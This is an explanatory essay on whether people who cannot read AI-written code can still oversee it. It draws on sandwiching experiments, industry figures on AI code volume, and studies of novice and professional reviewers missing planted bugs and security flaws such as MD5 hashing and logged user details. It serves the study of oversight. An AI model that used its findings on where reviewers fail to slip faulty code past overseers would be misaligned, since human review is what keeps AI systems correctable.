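# Can people who cannot read AI-written code still judge it? What studies of beginning programmers show about oversight

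## What does it mean to judge software you cannot read?

When an AI system writes a program, an overseer has to decide whether to use it. The overseer may be an experienced engineer, an accountant who has never written code, or sometimes a second, weaker AI system. Researchers have found that beginning programmers often cannot tell what a short piece of code does and tend to assume it works. If an AI system programs much better than its overseer, the overseer may be in the same position as a beginner with everything the system writes. Whether that is so, and how much it would matter, depends on what judging a program involves.

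### Programs, tests and specifications

A program is a list of instructions for a computer that takes input and produces output. For example, a program for splitting a restaurant bill takes the total and the number of diners as input and produces the amount each diner owes.

A bug is a mistake in the instructions that makes the output wrong for at least some inputs. Suppose the bill program divides the total by the number of diners and rounds each share down to the nearest cent. It correctly splits $90 among three diners as $30 each, but it splits $100 as $33.33 each, which leaves the restaurant a cent short.

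A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output is already known, and checks that the program produces it. "$90 among three gives $30" is a unit test, and the faulty program passes it. A specification states what the program should do, either in ordinary language or in a formal notation that a computer can check. "The shares must add up exactly to the bill" is a specification. It covers every possible bill, not just one, and the program violates it. Anyone with a calculator could discover this without reading the code, provided they thought to try $100.

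Tests are most valuable when someone other than the author of the code writes them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on what research into AI coding tools has neglected, that developers rarely write their tests before they ask an AI tool for a program. The tool writes both the program and the tests, so the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user must also check whether they capture what she meant.

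### Supervising a more capable system

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let an overseer supervise an AI system that is more capable than the overseer at the task. Homeowners face a similar problem when they hire an electrician. Most cannot judge the wiring, but they can try every switch and pay a separate inspector to look behind the walls.

To test whether such a method works, an experimenter needs a way to know the right answer. The usual design is called sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. A non-expert wants something done but can neither do it nor supervise it unaided. A model can do it but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert takes no part in the work and judges the result at the end. The experimenter gives the non-expert some aid and measures how far the outcome falls short of what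 expert supervision would have achieved. One could test a checklist for car owners in the same way. The owners would use it to decide whether a garage had done a repair properly, and a master mechanic would then inspect the cars.

Programming is a convenient subject for these experiments because researchers can often check a non-expert's judgment of software against hidden tests instead of asking an expert. But the experiments still need either an expert or a known answer. They can therefore only simulate the case that worries people most, in which the AI system surpasses every available expert, and applying their results to that case is an extrapolation.

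### How much code AI writes

AI now writes most of the new code at leading laboratories. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed a stock-market prospectus in October 2026. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Anthropic did not define "contribution", and Montoro notes that it could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The percentage can vary a good deal with the definition. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the same point about an earlier 90% claim by Anthropic's chief executive, which it rejects.

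Other firms report similar figures. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest estimate EconoTimes gives comes from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

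The amount of code matters to an overseer at least as much as the share. Montoro also reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent eight hours only reading her current daily output would have under eleven minutes for each portion equal to a full day's output in 2024. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, puts the number of agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August at about 30,000. At that scale, reading everything closely is no longer realistic, however skilled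 the readers are.

People with no training in programming have begun to make software by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. The number of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that growth was fastest outside software development. Some of the new users build small tools that used to require an engineer, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

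*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest body of data on how people who cannot read code fare. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29% of the time. This small gap does not show that people can judge code without reading it, because Anthropic did not inspect the programs. An AI classifier read the transcript of each session and looked for signs of success, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own statement that the job was done. A user who is happy with a faulty program can therefore count as a success, and we cannot tell from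 the figures how often that happened.

### Understanding, verdict and result

According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote in an amended version of its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build its own successors safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Although people tend to mention oversight and understanding together, a person can have one without the other, and getting the software they wanted is separate from both.

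Understanding code, or comprehension, means knowing what it does. Researchers usually measure it by showing people a program and asking for its output on given inputs. A verdict is the overseer's decision about whether the program is correct. A person can reach the right verdict without reading the code. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but who tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches an unusual case that the script mishandles at the end of the month. Conversely, a programmer may see that the bill program rounds every share down and still wrongly approve it, because nobody told her that the shares must add up to the full bill.

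Even a right verdict does not guarantee a good result. Suppose the corrected bill program splits a bill equally, as specified, among a party in which one guest had only soup. "Correct" is the right verdict, but that guest overpays because the specification left out something the diners cared about. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of failure the specification gap, and use "verification gap" only for a user's inability to check the output. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and define a measure for each part. Task alignment is the similarity between the specification in the user's head and the one the agent has inferred, and verifiability is the expected agreement between the user's verdict and the true one.

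Wang and colleagues write that verification presupposes that users can understand what the agent hands over, but their formula only compares verdicts with the truth, so the accountant would score well on it. What an agent hands over does include more than code, and they want tools to show users previews and summaries. But a reader who takes understanding the agent's work to mean understanding its code has already accepted the most doubtful step in the case against unskilled overseers.

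### The argument from beginners

That case runs as follows.

1. Beginners often cannot tell what a piece of code does.
2. An overseer of a more capable AI system stands to that system's code as a beginner stands to a short program.
3. A sound verdict on code requires understanding what the code does.
4. Therefore overseers of more capable AI systems cannot judge the code those systems write.

"Sound" here means that the overseer can reliably tell right programs from wrong ones. Tossing a coin is not sound, even though it gives the right verdict half the time. The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises allow. If beginners *often* fail to understand code, it follows at most that overseers often cannot judge it, and how often has to be measured.

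The analogy between overseers and beginners can make oversight look either harder or easier than it is. Experienced engineers do not share beginners' trouble with the programming language itself, and in the Sonar survey that Wang and colleagues cite, less experienced developers reported the greatest struggle in reviewing an agent's work. That suggests skill helps, but it does not settle what happens when the author is far more skilled than the reader. Engineers also have to contend with length, which is not a problem for beginners reading a ten-line exercise. Wang and colleagues found that agents' repairs to real software were consistently longer than the reference solutions.

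The example of the accountant and the pocket calculator makes the claim that a verdict requires understanding look even weaker. Its defenders can reply, with only partial justification, that testing a program tells you only about the inputs you tried, and that you can't know which others to try without reading the code. Someone who tests the bill program on $30, $60 and $90 split among three people will never see the missing cent, but she could think of trying $100 just by knowing that money does not always divide evenly. The reply does hold for faults that nothing in the task would lead anyone to suspect, such as an error in splitting bills that occurs on only one date in the year. To find such a fault, someone or something has to examine the code or check it against a specification that covers all inputs.

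The argument is about whether an overseer can judge the code, so good results in practice do not refute it. If four in five of an AI system's programs are right, an overseer who approves everything without looking will get working software four times in five, even though she has judged none of it.

### Why false acceptance is the number to watch

A reviewer can err by rejecting a correct program, which usually leads to another attempt, or by accepting a faulty one, which puts it into use. The second error is a false acceptance, and many papers call its frequency the false positive rate.

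Suppose a reviewer checks 100 programs, 20 of which are wrong. If she accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, she accepts 72 right programs and 10 wrong ones. About 12% of the programs she accepts are wrong, compared with 20% if there had been no review. She has removed half of the wrong programs, but also eight right ones. The table compares her with three other reviewers of the same 100 programs.

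| Reviewer | Right programs accepted (of 80) | Wrong programs accepted (of 20) | Wrong share of what she accepts | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 50% of wrong | 72 | 10 | 12% | 82 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 90% of wrong | 72 | 18 | 20% | 74 |
| Accepts 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 72 | 2 | 3% | 90 |

The last column is plain accuracy, which Wang and colleagues suggest as one way to measure agreement with the truth. It is a poor guide to how well someone judges programs. The reviewer in the worked case scores 82, but someone who approves everything unread scores 80, because most of the programs were correct.

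Let *w* be the share of programs that are wrong, *a* the rate at which the reviewer accepts right programs, and *f* the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. The wrong share of what she accepts is *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*a*). This is lower than *w* only when *f* is lower than *a*, so review helps only if she accepts wrong programs less often than right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right, pushes *f* up towards *a*. When the two are equal, as in the third row, review leaves the wrong share unchanged while rejecting some good programs and creating a false sense of safety.

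The share of accepted programs that are faulty also depends on how often the AI system errs. If 50 of the 100 programs were wrong, the reviewer in the worked case would accept 70, and 25 of those (36%) would be faulty, even though she judged no worse than before. *f* is therefore a better basis for comparing experiments than this share. It should still be reported with *a*, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but also accepts no correct programs.

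## How well do beginning programmers understand code they did not write?

The argument from beginners depends on the claim that beginners often cannot tell what a piece of code does. Most of the evidence for this predates AI-written code and comes from programming teachers who were trying to find out why so many of their students could not write programs.

In 2001 a group led by Mike McCracken gave the same programming problems to students finishing introductory courses at several universities in the United States and elsewhere. Most did not get close to a solution. McCracken's group concluded that the students were poor at solving problems, in that they could not divide a task into parts, program each part and put the parts together. Raymond Lister, who taught programming in Sydney, suspected a simpler cause, that students could not write programs because they could not read them. In *On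 the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, Lister (2020) recalls that in 1999 his department could not afford to pay people to mark written exams for a large class, so it set multiple-choice questions instead. He worried that the exam would be too easy because nobody had to write any code, but his students did badly.

### The Leeds study

Lister convened a second group, usually called the Leeds group, to find out. Its study, *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (Lister, Adams and colleagues, 2004), tested 941 students in seven countries, most of them at or near the end of their first semester of programming. Of these, 556 took all twelve questions. In some questions, students had to work out what a short piece of code would produce. In others, a line was missing and they had to choose it from four candidates.

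Each of the 12 questions had four options, so a student who guessed every answer would average 3 correct. Of the 556 students, 23% scored between 0 and 4, as would about five in six pure guessers. More than half of the students came from one university, and they did better than the rest. Without them, the share scoring 0 to 4 rises to 29%. Across all the students, the average score was about 60%, and 27% scored 10 or more. The study shows that beginners differ enormously in how well they read code after much the same course. Some can read it, but a large minority have learned almost nothing that would help them do so.

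Question 2 was of middling difficulty, and students' mistakes on it matter for oversight. The code holds two lists of numbers in ascending order: 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7. It starts at the right-hand end of both lists and compares one number from each. If the two are equal, it adds one to a counter and moves one position left in both lists. If they differ, it moves left only in the list with the larger number. Programmers usually number the positions in a list from 0, so the last position in each list is 3. The code repeats these steps only while both positions are greater than 0.

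| Position in first list | Position in second list | Numbers compared | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 and 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | none, because the loop has stopped | 2 |

The code never compares the two 1s at position 0, so the counter ends at 2, which 65% of the students answered. The most common wrong answer, given by 21%, was 3. The lists have three numbers in common, so the code would produce 3 if it did what it seems meant to do. A reader who recognizes a method for counting shared numbers can count them in the lists without following the loop to its end.

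Making this mistake takes some skill. Lister, Simon and colleagues report in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* that academics shown Question 2 often gave the same wrong answer, 3. Students in the third quarter of the ranking mostly chose the correct answer, 2, but about 30% of them chose 3. In the bottom quarter, only 28% answered correctly, which is hardly better than chance, and their errors were spread over all the wrong options. People can therefore misunderstand a program because they cannot follow it, or because they grasp its purpose and stop reading. An overseer who cannot follow a program may at least know it, but one who has grasped its purpose and stopped reading has a reason to approve it and will miss any differences between what it does and what it is meant to do.

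The Leeds group examined the scratch paper of 56 students and found that those who wrote down each variable's value as it changed usually answered correctly, while those who wrote nothing were right half the time.

### Tracing and seeing the purpose

Working through code by hand in this way is called tracing. Lister built a theory around tracing in which beginners develop through three stages.

In the first stage, a student cannot trace code reliably. She may think that "x = y" links the two variables, so that changing one later also changes the other. She may also act as if something intelligent inside the computer knew what she wanted her program to do.

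In the second stage, a beginner can trace code, but tracing is her only way to find out what it is for. She chooses some starting values, works out the result and guesses a rule that connects the two. Lister gives the example of a short program that sorts three numbers from largest to smallest. Students often try it on 1, 2 and 3, get 3, 2 and 1, and conclude that it reverses the numbers. If they had started with 2, 1 and 3, they would have got 3, 2 and 1 again, which is not a reversal.

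In the third stage, the student can reason about every value a variable might hold. She no longer needs to try examples to see that, after the first step of the same program, the second number cannot be larger than the first, whatever the starting numbers were.

Lister warns against treating these stages as fixed types of student. The same person may reason in different ways within an hour, and may fall back a stage when they encounter something new, such as loops. Much of his evidence comes from sessions in which his doctoral student Donna Teague asked students to think aloud. These sessions can show how people reason, but not what share of beginners reason in each way.

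A student can trace a program correctly and still not know what it is for. To test for this, Lister and colleagues in Australia and New Zealand devised a type of question that asks students to "explain in plain English" what some code does. In the best-known example, the code goes through a list of numbers and sets a marker to "false" whenever a number is larger than the one after it. A good answer is that the code checks whether the list is in order. In *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Lister and colleagues report how 108 students answered this question in the final exam of their first programming course. One third gave the purpose. Half described the code piece by piece, often line by line, without saying what it was for. The wording was deliberately vague, so some of these students may have seen the purpose but thought the examiners wanted the details. One third may therefore be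 an underestimate, but seven of eight teachers who received the same instruction gave the purpose.

In *On Students' Usage of Tracing for Understanding Code*, Hassan and Zilles (2023) studied why students who trace code can still fail to explain it. They asked 15 students who had completed an introductory course to think aloud while working out what code did. One function counted the even digits in a number. A student traced it correctly on 1000, 1500, 1700 and several other numbers, but decided that it counted zeros, because zero was the only even digit in any of them. Another student tried small round numbers without success, then understood the function after trying 2398. When students picked unhelpful inputs, the interviewer suggested better ones, and students who traced these correctly always reached a correct explanation.

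Some participants traced the code incorrectly. One believed that a function continues after a "return" instruction, which ends it immediately. The Leeds group had found the same misconception across institutions and countries, and only 42% of its students correctly answered the question that tested for it. Hassan and Zilles had too few participants to say how common each problem is. The problems need different help, though, because someone else can supply a good input in seconds, while a reader who misunderstands the language will keep making mistakes with any input.

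### Predicting what AI-written code does

All these students read code that people had written. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested beginners on AI-written code. Its participants were 32 students at Northeastern University in Boston who had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course.

The problems came from an earlier experiment, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), in which 120 beginners described programs in ordinary language so that an AI system could write them. Zi and colleagues gave 947 of these descriptions to Code Llama, a model that Meta released in 2023, and obtained 42,702 different functions. They kept only descriptions from which the model had produced a working program at least 90% of the time, and selected five problems with eight functions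 for each. Half of these functions were correct and half faulty. Half had comments (notes for human readers), and half contained a loop or some other form of repetition.

Each student did five tasks, one for each problem. In each task, students first read the description and an example, then typed the output the program should give for three inputs. Next, they saw the code and typed the output it would actually give for the same inputs in a different order, or "ERROR" if they thought it would crash. Finally, they saw the right answers and wrote about what had happened. The researchers had told the students that the code might contain bugs.

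The bill-splitting program shows why the two sets of predictions can differ. When three diners split $100, the description requires the shares to add up to $100, so one diner must pay $33.34. The faulty code gives three shares of $33.33. A student who predicts a $33.34 share both times has understood the task but misread the program.

Zi and colleagues report that students passed the description part in 95 of the 160 tasks (59.3%) and the code part in only 52 (32.5%). To pass a part, students had to get all three outputs right.

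| | Passed the code part | Failed the code part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the description part | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Failed the description part | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

Misunderstood descriptions explain only part of students' difficulty with reading code. Students who failed the description part passed the code part only 18% of the time, but even when students had shown that they understood the task, they predicted the code's behavior correctly in only 42% of cases. They also did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code.

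Zi and colleagues found no clear effect of comments, loops, the choice of problem, earlier programming experience or how often a student used AI for coding. The study had only 32 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students raised without English got 68% of the individual outputs right on the descriptions, against 88% for those raised only with English. No such difference appeared on the code.

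When the researchers asked what had been difficult, 18 of the 32 students mentioned unfamiliar features of Python, such as its shorthand for reversing a word. Thirteen did not know a built-in function that the code used, and seven had trouble with basic concepts. Fourteen mentioned the code's style. Zi and colleagues judged that the model had usually written the compact code that experienced Python programmers prefer, which a first course seldom teaches. One student mistook a function that called itself, a standard technique, for an error. Four students complained that the code had too few comments, and five that it had too many.

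Much of this comes from not knowing the vocabulary, which a glossary or a request for simpler code might fix. But a reader who knows what every instruction does can still jump to a conclusion about the program's purpose, as the academics did with Question 2.

### Did the students trust the machine?

Twenty-nine of the 32 students at least once gave the same output for the code as for the description, although the code produced something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. Zi and colleagues suggest that the students showed automation bias. This bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

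The students' answers fit that explanation, but they fit others too. A student who cannot follow the code still has to answer, and her best guess is the output she has just worked out from the description. She may have no opinion about whether the machine is reliable. The "at least once" criterion is also easy to meet over fifteen predictions. And a fifth of the Leeds students made a similar error on Question 2, which involved no AI system. The researchers had no second group of students who believed that a person had written the same programs, so they could not separate trust in machines from the ordinary habit of reading a purpose into code.

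Older research on spreadsheets suggests that people generally tend to accept output as correct. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), studies of people who build spreadsheets found that they were far more likely to judge a wrong value correct than a correct value wrong. Seeing the spreadsheet produce values made people more confident in it, even with no sign of whether the values were right.

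The cause matters to an overseer mainly because it determines the remedy. If she trusts the machine too much, warnings or a record of its past errors may help, although the students in Zi and colleagues' study had been warned. If she relies on what the program is meant to do because she cannot follow the code, she needs another way to find out what it does.

### Predicting an output and giving a verdict

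The 32.5% figure is lower than some other reasonable measures of the same performance, and it does not measure how often beginners judge AI-written code correctly.

Part of the low figure comes from strict scoring. When each output is counted separately, students got about 81% right from the descriptions and a little over 45% right from the code. Together, the two ways of scoring imply that students got only about one output in five right in the 108 tasks where they failed the code part, so they had usually misread the program fairly thoroughly rather than missed just one output of three.

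Some mistakes had little to do with reading code. Students blamed carelessness for their failures in 25 of the 160 tasks. In one task, the code crashed on all three inputs, but a student marked only one as an error because it "felt wrong to put error for every single one."

The students also could not run the code. An overseer normally can, and running a program gives its output immediately, without any of the work that Zi and colleagues were measuring. Their experiment shows how well beginners do by reading alone.

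More important, the researchers asked students to predict outputs, not to judge whether the programs were correct. Sixteen of the 32 students reported that they could see at least one program was wrong but could not predict its output. Ten of them could point to exactly where the code departed from the description, and the other six knew only that it contained a bug. These students failed when scored on outputs, but an overseer in their position could have rightly rejected the program. A reader can reject a program after finding one discrepancy, such as a missing step, but must get every step right to predict its output, including steps unrelated to the fault.

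A student can also fail the output test on a correct program that she would rightly have approved. If a program is faulty, however, a student who gives the intended output instead of the actual one has in effect accepted the program on that input. These answers are the closest the experiment comes to measuring false acceptance, but 29 out of 32 is a count of students, not decisions, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from it.

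MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Logic Errors*, came closer to asking students whether code was correct. They showed 964 students in a first-year course three short C functions. Each function had one correct version and three faulty ones, one with a wrong operator, one with a wrong expression and one with a loop that ran outside the list. The students wrote down what they thought the function was for and listed any errors, having read that there might be none. They found the planted error in 34.5% of the faulty versions and reported no error in 92.8% of the correct ones.

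These students accepted about 93% of the right programs (*a* in the earlier formula) and at most 65.5% of the wrong ones (*f*). The true value of *f* may be lower, because the researchers also scored students as wrong if they reported an imaginary error in a faulty program instead of the real one, and an overseer who did that would still have rejected the program. If these students reviewed 100 programs, 20 of them wrong, they would accept about 74 of the 80 right ones and at most 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Up to 15% of the programs they accepted would be faulty, compared with 20% if nobody had reviewed them, so review by beginners has some value.

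The estimate is rough. The researchers counted a blank answer as "no error", so a student who skipped the question looks the same as one who approved the code. The students also had to guess each function's purpose from its code, which may have made them worse at finding faults than they would be with a specification. An overseer usually knows what she asked for. People wrote the functions, so the study does not show how students handle unfamiliar AI style.

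The same lopsided pattern appears among programmers of varied experience. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge short AI-written statements of what a function should guarantee. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both.

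### What newer studies add

Zi and colleagues call for their experiment to be repeated at another university and with a newer model, but nobody appears to have done either. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) found relatively little research on how well people understand AI-written code, and the results were mixed.

Code Llama is an older model, which probably affects some of the findings more than others. Half of the programs Zi and colleagues chose to show were faulty. A student today would see far fewer faulty programs, because current models solve most first-course exercises correctly. She could also ask for plainer code. Neither change would make her better at noticing the remaining faults, and Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, worry that students who rarely see a failure have little reason to look for one.

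*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) compares students in one course, which taught programming with AI from the start, to international averages on questions about tracing and explaining code. They did about as well as earlier students overall, and 11% better on a question that asked them to describe a piece of code's purpose in their own words. This may be because the course gave them practice in describing programs to an AI system. But since the averages came from other universities, the students may simply have been stronger.

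In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao (2025) had students extend existing programs with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students did markedly better work with Copilot, but understood the programs no better. Those who understood more had looked back at the code after writing it far more often than those who understood less.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code for them or with a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students who used the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. The students in the study averaged over five years of coding experience, so they were not beginners. Among those who used the agent, the less skilled understood their games less than the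 more skilled did, but their games were just as accurate, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

Left to themselves, students often check AI-written code lightly. Physics undergraduates in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) ran their programs and plotted the results, but when they inspected the code, they mostly asked whether it "looked right". Several did this knowingly, and kept their requests small enough to have a rough idea of what the code should look like. In *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), first-year students in a design course intervened more often because an AI system's output did not suit their project than because they thought it contained an error. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that non-coders, novices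 and professionals were similarly aware of the limitations of vibe coding, but that the ability to evaluate and debug the code depended on experience. Most of these people would learn nothing new from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

In the largest of the newer experiments, Pădurean and colleagues gave 917 students in a first C course at the University of Auckland a take-home exercise in which they described programs for an AI system to write. Whenever the system wrote a correct program, the researchers' software replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. The software could also run the program against hidden tests and show the student any test that failed.

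When the first program a student received contained a planted bug, the student's next step solved the problem 89.9% of the time. That figure includes students who asked the AI system to try again, which the researchers counted as a success if the new program was correct before they planted another bug in it. Among students who edited the code themselves, the rate was 92.2%, and the typical repair changed only four characters. The success rate was much lower, at 51.2%, for programs that had failed without a planted bug, often because the student had described the task badly.

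These students did far better than MacNeil and colleagues' students, who also faced small planted errors in short C functions. The comparison is loose, because the Auckland students had a week, could try several repairs and may have had help at home. But they also had a description of the task and a failed test, so they knew the program was wrong and only had to find out why.

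## Is an experienced reviewer of a stronger AI in the beginner's position?

The argument from beginners assumes that a person overseeing a more capable AI system is in the same position with its code as a beginner is with a short program. An engineer with ten years of experience reads the programming language fluently, but she may lack other things that the program's author has, some of which are harder to acquire than a language.

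### Four gaps between reader and author

Beginners mainly lack the language, including the features of Python that puzzled many of Zi and colleagues' students. A course can close this gap.

A reader can know a programming language without knowing the subject the code deals with. Suppose a website scrambles its users' passwords with a method called MD5. A good programmer who has never worked on security can follow every line of the code and not know that attackers can break MD5. The accountant who caught the mishandled case in her reconciliation script knew the subject but not the language.

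A reader who knows both may not have time to read everything, or may be unable to follow the author's idea even when someone explains it patiently. These last two gaps blur together, because a million easy steps keep a reader from following an argument as surely as one step she cannot grasp.

| What the reader lacks | Can teaching close the gap? | Does an experienced engineer have it? |
|---|---|---|
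| The language | Yes, within months | Rarely |
| The subject | Yes, one subject at a time | Often, outside her own field |
| Time for the volume | No | Yes, wherever agents write most of the code |
| The ability to follow the idea | No, or not in the time available | Nobody has measured it |

An overseer would remain a beginner permanently only if they could not follow the idea behind the code. Lack of time is the more pressing problem today, and it can affect even a reader as skilled as the code's author.

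### How many faults professionals find

Researchers were measuring how much professionals miss long before AI systems wrote code. For *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) recruited 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation who developed ground software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average. Each worked on three programs of 147 to 365 lines that other people had written. The programs contained 28 faults in total, most of which the original programmers had made by accident.

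Each professional used a different method on each program. In code reading, she worked out what each small piece did without being able to run the program, combined the pieces into an account of the whole, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, she could not see the code and used the specification to choose inputs, including values at the edges of what the program should accept. In structural testing, she chose inputs that would make every line run at least once, and received the specification only afterwards, to check the outputs.

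Code readers found an average of 5.09 faults per program, functional testers 4.47 and structural testers 3.25. The programs had a little over nine faults each, so even the readers missed nearly half. Across all three methods, the professionals found 49.8% of the faults but believed they had found 75.1%. Readers estimated their own success most accurately, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. Testers also overlooked about 30% of the faults visible in their test output.

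Seniority helped somewhat. The eight most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years' experience, found 5.00 faults per program, and the junior group found 3.90.

Many of the faults were simple. One routine reported that a list was empty when it contained one item, and another program listed its keywords in reverse alphabetical order. Any professional could have understood either fault without a long explanation. These people knew the language, had a specification and could have followed the idea, yet those who spent longer did not tend to find more. An experienced engineer can therefore get the same result as a beginner for a different reason. Finding faults in a program is difficult in itself, and even the program's author might have done no better.

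The share of faults a reviewer finds differs from her false acceptance rate. If she finds five of a program's nine faults, she will reject it. But if the author repairs only those five, four remain, and she may well accept the second version. She is more likely to wrongly accept a program with a single fault than one with many, and an AI system that usually gets things right will write more single-fault programs. If she has an even chance of finding the fault, she will accept half of them.

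NASA's software group made code reading part of its normal process after the experiment, but defects hardly fell. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, suspected that developers were reading carelessly because they expected later tests to catch whatever they missed. In a further experiment, developers who knew they could not test the program read it more effectively, which supported his suspicion. An overseer who expects an AI critic to check the code after her may relax in the same way. In a later NASA project, two developers read all the code, and only 26% of the faults were found by both, so a second human reader can add a lot.

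### Finding security flaws

A program with a security flaw can do everything its users ask, so ordinary use may never reveal the flaw. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested reviewers on a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better.

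This is partly because reviewers are often looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed a 160-line change to a program that registers users of a web service. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two flaws. The program wrote a new user's sensitive details to a log when it failed to save that user, and it used MD5 to protect passwords.

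Among the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the log and seven (21%) noticed MD5, so at least 25 found neither. Another 41 reviewers read a definition of a vulnerability and were asked to look for security problems. Of these, 46% noticed the log and 61% noticed MD5. Two more groups received the same request and a checklist. The checklist made no significant difference, even when it included only items relevant to the change. Across the three groups asked to look for security problems, a little over a quarter of reviewers found neither flaw.

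Asking reviewers to look for security problems did not teach them any cryptography. Many must already have known enough to recognize the flaws but had been thinking about other things. One said they had been focused on the code's structure and readability. But seven of the reviewers who missed MD5 even after this request blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

Every participant saw the flawed version, so the experiment cannot show how many would have raised a false alarm over a sound one. The participants were also volunteers, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end. Neither weakness is likely to explain such a large difference between randomly assigned groups.

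### Reviewing what AI systems write

People wrote the code in all of these experiments. Recent research on how professionals review AI-written changes relies largely on the records of software projects, where nobody knows how many faults a change contains. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several such studies. Many AI-written changes receive no review, and when they are reviewed, another automated agent often does much of the work. In an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. That could mean that the code had more faults, that reviewers were more careful, or that agents responded badly to comments. We can't tell from this result what share of the faults the reviewers caught.

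Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons that made sense for the project, and had evidence behind it beyond the automated checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. A survey cannot measure how well these people review, but their conditions concern time and missing background. A reviewer who did not understand the programming language would have asked for something else.

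An experienced reviewer who lacks the background to a change resembles a beginner who doesn't know the subject, though only for that change. When a colleague writes a strange-looking line, somebody in the office knows why it is there. The person who submits an agent's change may not know, and the reviewer then has to work out the reason herself.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who propose scalable oversight hope that a less capable overseer can manage because checking work takes less ability than producing it.

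Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback, thinks judging work is easier than producing it in almost every field of research and engineering. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that she would never have had. Christiano includes software among his examples, provided that the reviewer can use the program and that its author clearly explains what they did and why and writes good tests.

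Wei's broader example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. But visitors can check only the parts of the site they see. The site would still have worked normally with either of the flaws that Braz and colleagues planted.

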